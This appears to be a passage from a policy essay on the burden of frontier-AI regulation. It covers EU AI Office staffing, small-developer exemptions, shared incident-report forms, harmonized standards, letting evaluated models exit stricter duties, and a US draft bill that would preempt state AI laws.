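Stan reported in July that the AI Office had 36 evaluators, about one for each company that received a request for information in August. If a thorough evaluation takes six people two months, evaluators working on nothing else could complete 36 evaluations a year. That would have been enough for the 33 models on Epoch AI's list, but far too few if the office had to examine 165 models and their major updates.

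The staff also have to read what companies send them and follow up on complaints. Gao (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* that the Commission has opened complaints channels for the public and for whistleblowers, in addition to the one for companies that build on general-purpose models. Those channels could help, since the EU's own monitoring missed the attack on Hugging Face. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned of it from a corporate blog post.

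The national authorities that will supervise high-risk systems are less prepared. Gao reports that by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which office would be their single contact point. A company could have trouble finding anyone to answer a question about its hiring tool.

When a regulator is short of staff, a broad threshold also takes evaluators' time away from dangerous models, since they may spend two months on a harmless one.

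### Reducing the burden

Company-size tests spare small developers the fixed costs of compliance, which burden them most. But they also exempt small developers with capable models, and a test based on spending instead of revenue would cover only the well-funded ones. A softer version would require small developers above the compute threshold to register and report serious incidents, and require frameworks and audits only from large developers. At the Commerce Department's estimate of 333 hours a year, even a company with 20 employees could manage that, and the regulator would at least know that the model exists.

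Regulators lose very little by accepting one report for several regimes. SB 53 already lets California's Office of Emergency Services designate a federal incident-reporting rule that is at least as strict as the state's, which developers can then follow instead. A developer that does so and breaks the federal rule also breaks state law, so California can still enforce its law. The same approach could work between states and with the EU if they all agreed on a common form and the shortest deadline. A shared form might omit details that one regulator wants, but that regulator could ask for them afterwards. The greater danger is that regulators all rely on one office to receive the report and that office fails to pass it on.

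A code or technical standard saves companies from guessing what a vague duty means. In the EU, a provider that follows an official harmonized standard is presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers, while following the Code of Practice is one way to demonstrate compliance. Small companies gain most, because they can't afford to develop and defend their own methods, but large companies can afford to send more people to the meetings where drafters decide what a standard requires. A standard also covers only the dangers its drafters thought of, so a company could meet every clause and still release a model with a new kind of dangerous ability. Regulators can limit this risk by keeping the power to investigate companies that follow the standard.

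Letting a model leave the strict layer after a clean evaluation helps developers of harmless models, whatever their size. In the earlier invented example, a compute threshold flagged 46 models, 16 of them dangerous. Suppose each evaluation costs $1 million and the later duties cost $2 million a year for three years. Without an exit, the total is $322 million. If only the models that evaluators judged dangerous had to continue, the total would be about $141 million, a saving of more than half. However, evaluators would mistakenly let 1.6 dangerous models leave the strict layer, on average.

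A model can also become more dangerous after it exits, if its developer trains it further or gives it new tools. An exit should therefore lapse after a major change, and the duty to report incidents should continue. With those conditions, allowing exits seems better than raising the threshold, which would also exempt models that nobody had tested.

Federal preemption, in which a national law overrides state ones, would remove the most visible duplication. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), a discussion draft that Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released in June would, for three years, have overridden state laws on the development of AI models but not laws on their use. It would have "federalized" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, and state attorneys general could still have enforced the national standards.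 It would also have overridden California's requirement that developers publish summaries of their training data.

The savings would be modest for now, because the three states' laws cover nearly the same few companies, and the loss could be larger. Brad Carson of the policy group ARI told Roll Call that the draft would turn the current floor for state legislation into a federal ceiling. Algorithmic progress strengthens his argument. If efficiency improved sixfold a year, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today would take less than 5 × 10^23 after three years. During that time, states would have been unable to lower their thresholds, and Congress might not have acted.

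Anthropic says it wants only narrow preemption of state law. In a statement that Mowshowitz quotes, Anthony Cimino, its head of federal affairs, favors common federal standards for publishing test results and reporting incidents, but would leave the states a role in areas such as child protection, whistleblowing, liability and standards for independent evaluators. He adds that some members of Congress are reluctant to pass an AI law unless it limits regulation somewhere. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic's draft was too weak to justify overriding the states at all.

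Congress could achieve most of the savings on incident reports without preemption. It could set a national minimum, create a single federal form, and require states to accept that form wherever their own rules ask for the same information. States could still require yearly audits or set lower thresholds, and companies would do extra work only where a state's law was stricter.
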